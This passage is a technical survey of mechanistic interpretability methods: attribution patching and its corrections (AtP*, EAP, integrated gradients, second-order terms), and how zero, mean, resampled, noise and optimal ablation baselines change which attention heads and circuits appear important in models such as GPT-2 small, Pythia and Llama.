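On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were close to real patching for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poor for whole residual streams and the first MLP. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, later measured a similar difference on other prompts. The median error was 5% for head outputs and 42% for the residual stream in GPT-2 small, and 4% and 45% in Pythia-410M.

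Attribution patching is usually more accurate for a head's output than for the whole residual stream. A head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so patching it moves the model only a short way from where the researcher took the gradient, while patching the stream replaces everything at that position. Layer norm adds to the error for the stream because it removes the stream's overall length, so the estimated effect is zero for any part of a patch that points along the stream.

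Suppose the residual stream is a vector with two coordinates, (3, 4), and the metric is the first coordinate after the vector is scaled to length 1, so it starts at 0.6. If a head adds 0.5 to the first coordinate, the metric rises by 0.0585 and the gradient estimate is 0.064, an error of 9%. If the whole stream is replaced with (−4, 3), the metric changes by −1.4, but the gradient estimate is only −0.8.

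Nanda suggests treating the layer norm's scaling factor as a constant when computing the gradient. This is reasonable if the layer norm only keeps activations in range, but not if the rescaling is part of the model's computation. Nanda also expects the estimate to work better near the output than in early layers, whose effects pass through more nonlinear steps.

### Saturated attention

A small patch can still cause a large error if it changes where a head attends. When the scores of all other positions stay fixed, the weight on one position is a sigmoid function of its own score s, measured relative to theirs:

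weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

slope = weight × (1 − weight)

At a score of 5, the weight is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066. If a corrupted query lowers the score to −1, the weight falls to 0.269, a change of −0.72, but the linear estimate of that change is −6 × 0.0066 = −0.04. The head has moved most of its attention elsewhere, and attribution patching misses nearly all of this change.

In the opposite direction, the estimate is too large. At a score of −1 the slope is 0.197, so raising the score to 5 gives an estimated change of 1.18. The true change is still 0.72, and an attention weight can't rise by more than 1. Computing the estimate in both directions takes one extra backward pass and can expose some saturated heads.

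Weights near zero are just as difficult. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a small weight becomes large only after its score has risen by about the logarithm of 1/weight, which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. That rise brings the weight to about 0.5, but the gradient predicts an increase of less than 0.05. The estimate is much closer when a weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7, with a predicted increase of 0.36 and a true increase of 0.40.

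### Repairing the estimate: AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues developed a corrected version, AtP\*, that addresses two causes of false negatives, components that matter but receive a low score.

AtP\* corrects for saturation in queries and keys. It combines the altered query or key with the unaltered rest of the head, recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it linearly, and multiplies the actual change in attention weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights. In the example above, it would use −0.72 instead of −0.04. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes. Only the first softmax after the patch is exact, so if a head's output changes where a later head attends, the estimate still treats that later softmax as linear.

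AtP\* also corrects for cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which is likely when later components oppose an earlier head. Suppose a head's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through a single later layer, is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the head drops far down the ranking.

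The remedy, called GradDrop, recomputes the gradients while ignoring everything that passes through one layer's contribution, and repeats this for each layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides the sum by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, ignoring the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00 for this head, ignoring the head's own layer gives 0, and ignoring any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. It matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the head's estimate is no longer close to zero.

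GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer. Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons in Pythia-12B that had been severe false negatives before the correction. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

After ranking the components, Kramár and colleagues actually patch the highest-ranked ones, a step they call verification. Verification takes one run per component and removes false positives, but it doesn't catch false negatives far down the list. To check for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. If the effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates that component's effect. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on any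 effect the ranking could have missed.

Tests of attribution patching and AtP\* used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most influential components with less computation than patching in random order, in blocks or in random subsets, and AtP\* improved on it. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. These tests evaluated how the methods ranked the components, not how accurately they estimated the size of each effect.

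### From heads to connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, the connections between one component's output and a later component's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the metric's gradient at the later component's input, takes the absolute value, averages over prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the version that Zhang and Wang used, and EAP scored all of them on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. The metric must have a nonzero gradient in the unpatched run, which rules out measures such as KL divergence that are at their minimum there.

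Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand. EAP recovered the known circuit better on two of them. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone on the one task where they tried it.

EAP's scores can be inaccurate despite its success. On a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variance in the real ones. Syed and colleagues also fitted a line with a slope of 0.53 and took this as a sign that EAP overstates effects about twofold. The slope is weak evidence for that, because an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and the slope would be about the same if the two sets of scores were equally spread out but agreed poorly. They found better evidence in individual outlying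 edges, where the effect levelled off as they moved the activation gradually towards its corrupted value.

#### Averaging the gradient along the way

Integrated gradients addresses the same problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. For the saturated attention weight, five evenly spaced points between scores of 5 and −1 give an average slope of 0.122 and an estimated change of −0.73. The true change is −0.72.

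Applying this to each head separately takes a lot of compute, because the other heads have to keep their original activity while one head's activity changes. With 10 points, the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1-8B need 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while patching every head directly needs only 1,024 forward passes.

EAP-IG, the version for edges, moves all the senders together and needs only one forward and one backward pass per point, however many edges there are. As Zhang and Wang explain, an edge's score then depends on how the metric responds while everything else is changing too, so it no longer estimates the effect of patching that edge alone.

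### Measuring and correcting the error

Zhang and Wang analysed the error with the next term of the Taylor series, the expansion that attribution patching cuts off after the linear term. Write δ for the change in the activation and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes:

true effect = ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The linear term is the attribution patching estimate. Adding the quadratic term corrects for curvature at the starting point. Zhang and Wang also use that term to predict which estimates are unreliable:

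reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇f · δ|

A high score means low reliability, despite the score's name. At a score of 1, the correction is as large as the estimate. The correction requires only the product of the Hessian and δ, which a second backward pass can compute without forming the full Hessian. On GPT-2 small, the second pass raises the time per prompt from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds.

For larger patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and apply the correction at each one. The saturated attention weight shows why this may be necessary:

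| Method | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|
| True change | −0.724 |
| Attribution patching | −0.040 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | −0.731 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | −0.158 |
| Second-order correction, 2 steps | −0.724 |

The reliability score here is about 3, a clear warning, but a single correction recovers little of the missing effect. The two-step result is better than usual because the errors in its steps happen to cancel.

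The score works as a coarse filter. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad, but each false alarm leads to just one unnecessary correction.

To apply the correction to many heads, Zhang and Wang describe computing one joint product and reading off each head's part. That part also contains the head's interactions with all the other heads, which wouldn't arise from patching it alone, so the result can differ from the correction in the formula.

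#### Errors in the most important heads

One correction reduced the median error for head outputs by 72–90%, depending on the model. The median describes a typical head, however, and a researcher mostly cares about the few with large effects. For the five heads with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang measured the average error as a share of the range of all true effects. The results were much worse, and the benefit of the correction varied:

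| Model and task | Attribution patching | 1 step | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual prompts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

For Pythia-410M on IOI, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual prompts, even five steps barely help.

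Curvature is probably only part of the reason for these large errors. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on the IOI task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. This suggests that something in the calculation or the comparison with real patching also contributes.

#### Head 4.11

If a researcher only needs candidates for real patching, the order of the heads matters more than the size of the errors. Zhang and Wang compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of heads in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, so the rankings agreed on roughly 68% to 86% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The second-order correction changed τ by no more than 0.015.

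Much of the disagreement can be among heads that have little effect. In GPT-2 small, τ on the IOI task was 0.57, but attribution patching still found 25 of the 26 heads with the largest effects over 50 prompts. It missed head 4.11, which ranked 7th by real patching, with an effect of 0.765, but 27th by the estimate, with an effect of 0.174. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged the head beforehand.

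Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues identified it as a previous-token head that supplies the induction heads' keys. The mistaken label doesn't affect the ranking, but the correct role may help explain the error in the head's estimated effect, because that effect reaches the answer through the softmaxes of a chain of later heads.

Attribution patching works less well on other tasks, such as Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. On average, attribution patching recovered only 52% of the ten most influential heads on this task, and the five-step correction recovered 59%.

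### Four other approaches

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces GIM, which changes how gradients pass through the softmax and the layer norm. Its main target is a form of compensation within a single head. Let o be the head's weighted average of values and g the gradient of the metric with respect to o. The slope of the metric with respect to the score of position i is

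A_i g · (v_i − o)

If two positions have the same value vector and share all the attention, then v_i equals o and the slope is zero for both. Lowering one score shifts attention to the other position, which supplies the same information. Actually patching one score would also have no effect, so the linear approximation is accurate here. GIM is designed to credit such redundant scores rather than to predict the effects of single patches.

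That may be why it performs so differently across tests. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report head errors of 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with their own correction. But for the five most important heads, GIM was worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. The AtP\* figure needs caution because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of the method and tested it on head outputs, while the softmax correction in AtP\* is for queries and keys.

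*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients that follow different rules for passing credit backward through the network. On 100 IOI prompts, it matched real patching better than attribution patching did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Ordinary gradients are least accurate there, so RelP has less room to improve the estimates for individual heads.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which corrects the estimates without changing how the gradients are computed. The method patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error of their estimates, and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17–26% compared with using the same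 time only to check estimates by patching.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, and in an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. For attention heads in two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues therefore used calibration prompts to learn each head's average error, then corrected the estimate of its average effect on new prompts. This reduced the error on factual completion by 75–79%. The calibration is worthwhile only when a researcher analyses thousands of prompts. Because errors can recur, averaging over more prompts removes random variation but leaves any consistent error in place.

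The spectral method in *Beyond Patching*, from November 2026, ranks heads without using a corrupted prompt. It averages the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt. Within each attention layer, it then applies singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. A head scores highly if it contributes a lot to these directions and if the layer's gradients are consistent across prompts.

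On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, *Beyond Patching* reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants. On IOI, the method's ten highest-ranked units in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. But a large weight gradient shows only that changing the head's weights would change the loss, not that the head's activity caused the difference in output between two prompts. The method also scores only a head's value and output matrices, so it doesn't directly measure how the queries and keys determine where the head attends. The paper still uses corrupted activations to test the circuits it finds.

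### Stable rankings and faithful circuits

A ranking of heads is of limited use if small changes to the experiment alter it. Zhang and Wang cite a variance analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026) that found EAP-IG unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change. A researcher can check for this by repeating the ranking on new samples of prompts and on paraphrases.

Some variation comes from the model rather than the method. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) ranked more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B separately for addition problems with different numbers of digits. The rankings fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number used noticeably different edges from problems with a longer second number, and the model's accuracy on such mirrored problems sometimes differed by over 20 percentage points. A single ranking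 pooled over all addition problems may describe none of these groups well.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether the highest-ranked edges work together as a circuit. It builds circuits of increasing size from a ranking and measures how far their performance deviates from the full model's. Zhang and Wang report these deviations, where lower is better (the multiple-choice task is MCQA, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions):

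| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Second-order, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The five-step correction does best in five of the six settings. EAP-IG improves on plain EAP in the two smaller models but does worse in all three Gemma settings. On MIB's other measure, which rewards circuits for recovering as much performance as possible, EAP-IG beats EAP in every setting. Neither measure tests how well a score predicts the effect of patching one edge, so a method can do well on MIB and still score individual components inaccurately.

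### When to patch for real

Attribution patching ranks head outputs most reliably when the two prompts are similar, the heads are fairly late in the model, and no important attention weight moves from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. They recommend only the softmax correction for attention components over many prompts, because cancellation varies from prompt to prompt and tends to average out. They suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, since there are few layers and the linear estimate is less reliable for them.

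Estimating every head's effect and then patching only the top heads still saves most of the compute. Patching all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1-8B on 100 prompts takes 102,400 forward passes. Estimating all the effects takes about as much compute as 400 forward passes, and patching the top 50 heads takes another 5,000, for a total of around 5% of the full sweep. For whole heads on a few prompts, a full sweep may be fast enough to make the estimate unnecessary. The estimate is more useful for individual positions, neurons and edges.

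Any claim about the size of a head's effect, including the claim that it has none, requires actual patching. Saturation or cancellation can make an estimate far too low, and head 4.11 received a low estimate even though it was among the ten most influential heads. The random-subset test can put a likely upper bound on the size of a missed effect, but it assumes that effects add up, which is false when heads compensate for one another.

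## How the corrupted baseline shapes the result

Even an exact patch measures a head's effect only relative to the activity that replaces it, so it can reveal only what differs between the clean input and the baseline. Two researchers who patch the same head on the same prompt can get different scores if they use different baselines, even if neither made a mistake.

### What each replacement removes

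Suppose a single number describes a head's output. It is 11 when the right name comes first in the sentence and 9 when it comes second, and both orders are equally common. On a clean prompt with the right name first, the possible replacements are:

| Replacement | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −11 |
| Mean over all prompts | 10 | −1 |
| Output from a prompt with the other order | 9 | −2 |
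| Output from a prompt with the same order | 11 | 0 |

Later components may rely on receiving a value of about 10 on every prompt. Zero ablation removes this constant part along with the information about the order, so it can do a lot of damage unrelated to names. Mean ablation removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses the same decomposition to explain why the two methods measure different kinds of importance.

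Zero and mean ablation replace a head's output directly. The other common baselines use a corrupted prompt, and either copy the head's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run or restore its clean activation in the corrupted run.

| Baseline | Removes | Preserves | How unnatural it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the head writes | Nothing | Often far from any normal output |
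| Mean | What varies across the reference prompts | What those prompts share | Usually close to normal outputs, but may match none of them |
| Resampling from another prompt | What is specific to the clean prompt | What the two prompts share | A normal output, but perhaps in an abnormal combination |
| Gaussian noise on a word's embedding | Much of the information about that word | The other words | The noisy embedding corresponds to no word |
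| Matched token swap | The difference between two words | The rest of the sentence | The corrupted prompt is a normal sentence |

Researchers first used Gaussian noise to study factual recall. This method needs no second prompt, but the result depends heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than the original amount.

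A head can also be zeroed at the wrong step. A layer multiplies its heads' outputs by a projection matrix, which mixes them. Zeroing a head's coordinates before this step removes only that head, but zeroing the same coordinates afterwards removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two versions on a copying task with 144 heads. The scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. When heads were zeroed before the projection, their ranking hardly changed on a separate set of prompts (rank correlation 0.974), so random variation between prompts can't explain the disagreement.

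Zero and mean ablation sometimes agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and each figure varied by about 6 points between samples. These heads therefore matter under both baselines, but the study normally uses zero ablation, so the result doesn't show that mean ablation would select the same heads. In *Thinking Sparks!*, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

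### Why Wang and colleagues averaged over three names

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results on the IOI task, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They chose mean ablation instead, so they had to decide which sentences to average over.

To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar as ordinary IOI sentences but no repeated name and no single right answer. The average therefore still carries the information that a name belongs at a certain position, but not the repetition or the identity of the names. Ordinary IOI sentences all repeat a name, so a head that signals the repetition gives much the same output on each. Averaging over them would preserve that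 signal, and knocking out the head would leave part of its effect intact.

They also computed a separate average for each sentence template. The same position might contain a verb in one template and a noun in another, so a common average would have blended the two.

The choice of corrupted baseline helps determine which heads count as part of the circuit. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small explains how the model chooses between the names in the prompt, but largely doesn't explain why it predicts a name in the first place.

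### Noise and token swaps on the same word

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the second "John" in the IOI prompt, swapping the token for "Mary" and adding Gaussian noise to its embedding with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. In both cases, they restored one head's clean output at a time and applied their two-standard-deviation rule for detecting heads.

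They repeated the comparison with three metrics. Besides the logit difference, these were the probability of the right name and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from that of the clean run. A minus sign marks heads whose restoration made the result worse:

| Metric | Detected with both | Only with the swap | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7 (−), 11.10 (−) | None | 3.0 |
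| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 (−) | 8.10, 9.9 | 3.0, 0.10 (−), 11.10 (−) |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 (−), 11.10 (−) | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 (−) |

All of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. With the logit difference as the metric, changing the corruption adds just one head, so the two baselines agree well. With the other metrics, the noise baseline misses head 9.9, the only name mover that the swap detects.

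The disagreement was larger on the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small completes a year range with a later year. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the last two digits of the first year, either by adding noise or by changing them to "01". With the logit difference as the metric, both methods detected heads 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4. Changing the digits to "01" also detected 6.9 and 8.11, which belong to circuits that other researchers had found with more detailed methods. Noise instead detected 0.9 and 8.10, along with three heads that apparently made the answer worse, and its scores formed no clear pattern.

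In a small model that completes Python documentation, heads 3.0 and 3.6, which move the correct variable name to the end of the prompt, passed the threshold with every combination of corruption and metric. The strongest heads may therefore still be identified when the baseline changes, even if others are not.

Noise can exaggerate or understate effects relative to the swap. For MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as the swap did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the swap produced peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

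### Does noise break the mechanism?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give the indirect object, which is the correct answer, an average attention weight of 0.58. After a token swap, they attend in the same way, but with the names' roles reversed. Under noise, they split their attention between the indirect object (0.26) and the first mention of the subject (0.21).

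This split is weak evidence on its own. If the model no longer has information about which name occurred twice, it has no basis for favouring either, and could reasonably divide attention between them as it would in an ordinary sentence with three different names. Zhang and Nanda tested the mechanism more directly by restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after a token swap, a full recovery, but only to 0.49 under noise.

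One possible reason is that an S-inhibition head has to attend to the second "John" before it can use the value restored there. If "Mary" replaces that "John", the position still holds a repeated name, so the head can attend to it as usual, but a noisy embedding may not match the head's query. If so, an unrelated third name might cause the same failure, even though the sentence would be natural. Comparing the results from noise and from a third name would show how much of the shortfall comes from unnatural activations and how much from the missing repetition.

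Head 0.10 is another reason to be cautious about noise. It normally attends from the second "John" to the first and helps the model detect the repetition. But when the input is corrupted with noise, restoring the head's clean output appears to harm the model's performance, and the effect is large enough to pass the threshold for both probability and KL divergence. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative but recommend token swaps wherever a suitable matched word exists.

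### Which name to corrupt

The two corruptions above target the same word. Zhang and Nanda also left the second "John" alone and replaced both names in the first clause. On the running example, the two token swaps give:

- Clean prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Second subject swapped: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
- Both first names replaced: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to"

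Swapping the second subject makes the name movers attend to "John" and copy it to the output. Restoring an S-inhibition head shifts their attention towards the first name, "Mary", which is still in the sentence, so several name movers begin to copy "Mary" at once. Restoring a single name mover recovers only that head's contribution to "Mary".

When both first names are replaced, restoring an S-inhibition head can still make the name movers attend to the first name. But that name is now "Alice", so copying it doesn't help raise "Mary" above "John". A restored name mover, however, already carries "Mary" in its output.

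The results fit this account. With the logit difference as the metric, swapping the second subject detected three S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers (9.9). Replacing the first two names detected all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and the two negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads. Adding noise to the first two names detected the same five heads.

The detection rule probably makes the contrast sharper, because its threshold of two standard deviations depends on the effects of all the heads. In an invented example with 144 heads, four steering heads each have an effect of 0.30, three name movers each have an effect of 0.08, and the rest have none. The threshold is then 0.11, so the rule misses all three name movers. If the corruption reduces the steering heads' effects to zero, the threshold falls to 0.02 and the rule detects the name movers, although their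 effects haven't changed.

Together, the two token swaps detect nine of the circuit's 26 heads. They couldn't have detected some of the others. The previous-token heads, for example, act at "went", where the two runs are identical if only the second subject changes.

Heimersheim and Nanda list further corruptions of an IOI sentence and the property that each one traces. Applied to the running example, some of them are:

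| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John, the second name | The answer's name and position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John, the first name | The answer's name only |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | The repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | All the names and the repetition |

They recommend small changes like the first two for exploration, since these narrow down what a head responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

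### Changing the word, the letter or both

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, applied this idea to counting letters. Their clean prompt might be "The number of a's in apple is", with the answer 1. They used three corruptions:

| Corruption | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The number of a's in ada is | 2 |
| Letter | The number of p's in apple is | 2 |
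| Both | The number of p's in ada is | 0 |

The letter comes before the word in every template, so patches at the letter's position must score zero when only the word changes. Changing the letter makes that position testable, but it can also alter activity at the word, because later positions can read from earlier ones.

In Qwen2.5-3B, none of the three corruptions revealed a specialised head that carries letter information to the end of the prompt. Small effects appeared across many layers, and the heads with the highest scores had no interpretable attention pattern. One late head, 32.4, consistently scored about −10% to −15%, so restoring its clean output made the right answer less likely relative to the other answers.

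Datta and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many heads, but the models can barely do the task. Their accuracy is close to the 33% expected by chance, and Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost everything. Even a carefully matched baseline can't reveal the heads behind an ability that a model doesn't have. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt and favoured it less on the corrupted one. For a model that nearly always answers "1", many of these pairs probably measure what weakens its preference for "1", which may have little to do with counting.

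Their averages also make isolated effects look typical, because they weight each score by its own size. A head that scores 0.3 on one prompt and 0 on nine others gets an average of 0.3, instead of the unweighted average of 0.03.

### The same circuit with different scores

The baseline matters for whole circuits as well as single heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the 26-head IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original study. They kept the circuit and changed how they removed the rest of the model.

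Replacing the other heads' activity with activity from individual three-name sentences gave lower scores than replacing it with an average. Removing activity outside the circuit's heads at every position also gave lower scores than distinguishing between the positions that the circuit specifies. Removing connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score also rose as Miller and colleagues included more sentences in the average.

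One of the high scores came from the closest test of Wang and colleagues' claim. They had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and this test removes all other connections. The median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The circuit probably leaves out connections that reduce this preference.

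The scores also varied from prompt to prompt. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit can therefore behave quite unlike the model on many sentences even when the average score is 87%.

In a further test, Pythia-2.8B had to name the sport of a football, baseball or basketball player. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a player of a different sport. Both methods remove information about the original player, but resampling also adds information that points to a wrong sport.

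### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing an activation, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or leave it with contradictory information. If the aim is to measure how much a head contributes, damage from spoofing is measurement error.

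They propose replacing the head's output with the constant that does the least damage. Let M(x) be the model's normal prediction on prompt x, M(x, a) its prediction when the head's output is fixed at a, and L the loss between the two. The optimal constant is

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over prompts x

In practice, researchers approximate the best constant replacement for a head's output by starting from the mean output and improving it by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement's loss is the average of the losses of many constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any further damage from zero, mean or randomly resampled activity must therefore come from spoofing.

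Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small during the IOI task. The table gives the optimal constant's damage as a share of each method's damage for the median component. It also gives each method's rank correlation with patching from a matched three-name sentence:

| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this | Correlation with matched patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
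| Resampled IOI sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over three-name sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched three-name sentence | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Optimal ablation gives the ranking closest to the one from matched sentences, without requiring anyone to write them. This helps in practice because many behaviours have no obvious matched prompt with the same number of tokens.

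Optimal ablation also makes proposed circuits look better. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the loss was 32% lower than with matched sentences, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the other methods overstate how much of the model's behavior a circuit fails to capture. This is plausible, but they trained the replacement constants and selected the circuit together, so the constants may account for some of the improvement by pushing the model towards the usual kind of answer.

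Researchers have also corrupted the subject in factual prompts with an optimal constant instead of Gaussian noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring five attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6% of the right answer's probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. Restoring layers that seemed unimportant recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. The constant therefore gives a much clearer contrast between layers, but this isn't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows each layer's true contribution.

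### States that the model never reaches

An intervention can put a model into an abnormal state even when every part of that state is normal. Suppose a model's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved that such combinations exist for every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

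Patching a head carries a similar risk, because the head's output comes from one run and the rest of the residual stream from another. Grant and colleagues measured the problem for three related methods: adding the average difference between two kinds of state, rebuilding the activity from a learned set of features, and swapping learned directions between runs. All three moved the model's states away from their normal distribution. The measurements don't show how far patching a single head moves them.

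#### Harmless and harmful divergence

When a state leaves the normal range, the abnormal part can't affect the output if later layers don't use it. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for claims about the overall computation, though it could still mislead a researcher who studies the intermediate steps.

They call divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. In their example, a small network has three hidden units and answers "A" if their sum is positive. On normal A inputs, either the first unit is active at 0.25 or the second at 0.5. On B inputs, all three are inactive. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B states gives a sum of 0.5, so the network answers "A" and the intervention looks successful. But all of the 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no normal input activates, so the intervention used neither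 of the network's normal pathways to "A".

An average isn't automatically a safe baseline. In the same network, the mean of the two normal A states produces a sum of exactly 0, so the network wouldn't classify that mean as A.

Some effects of patching appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, "C", and a context value. On normal states, the network never gives "C" when the context value is below 1. The patched state still gives "A" below 0.75 but gives "C" above it, so a test that used only values below 0.75 would miss the problem.

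#### Keeping patched states normal

Their proposed remedy applies to the method that learns which directions to swap. During training, they penalize moving the patched state away from the average of normal states with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version of the penalty reduced the distance between patched and normal states from 0.032 to 0.007. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

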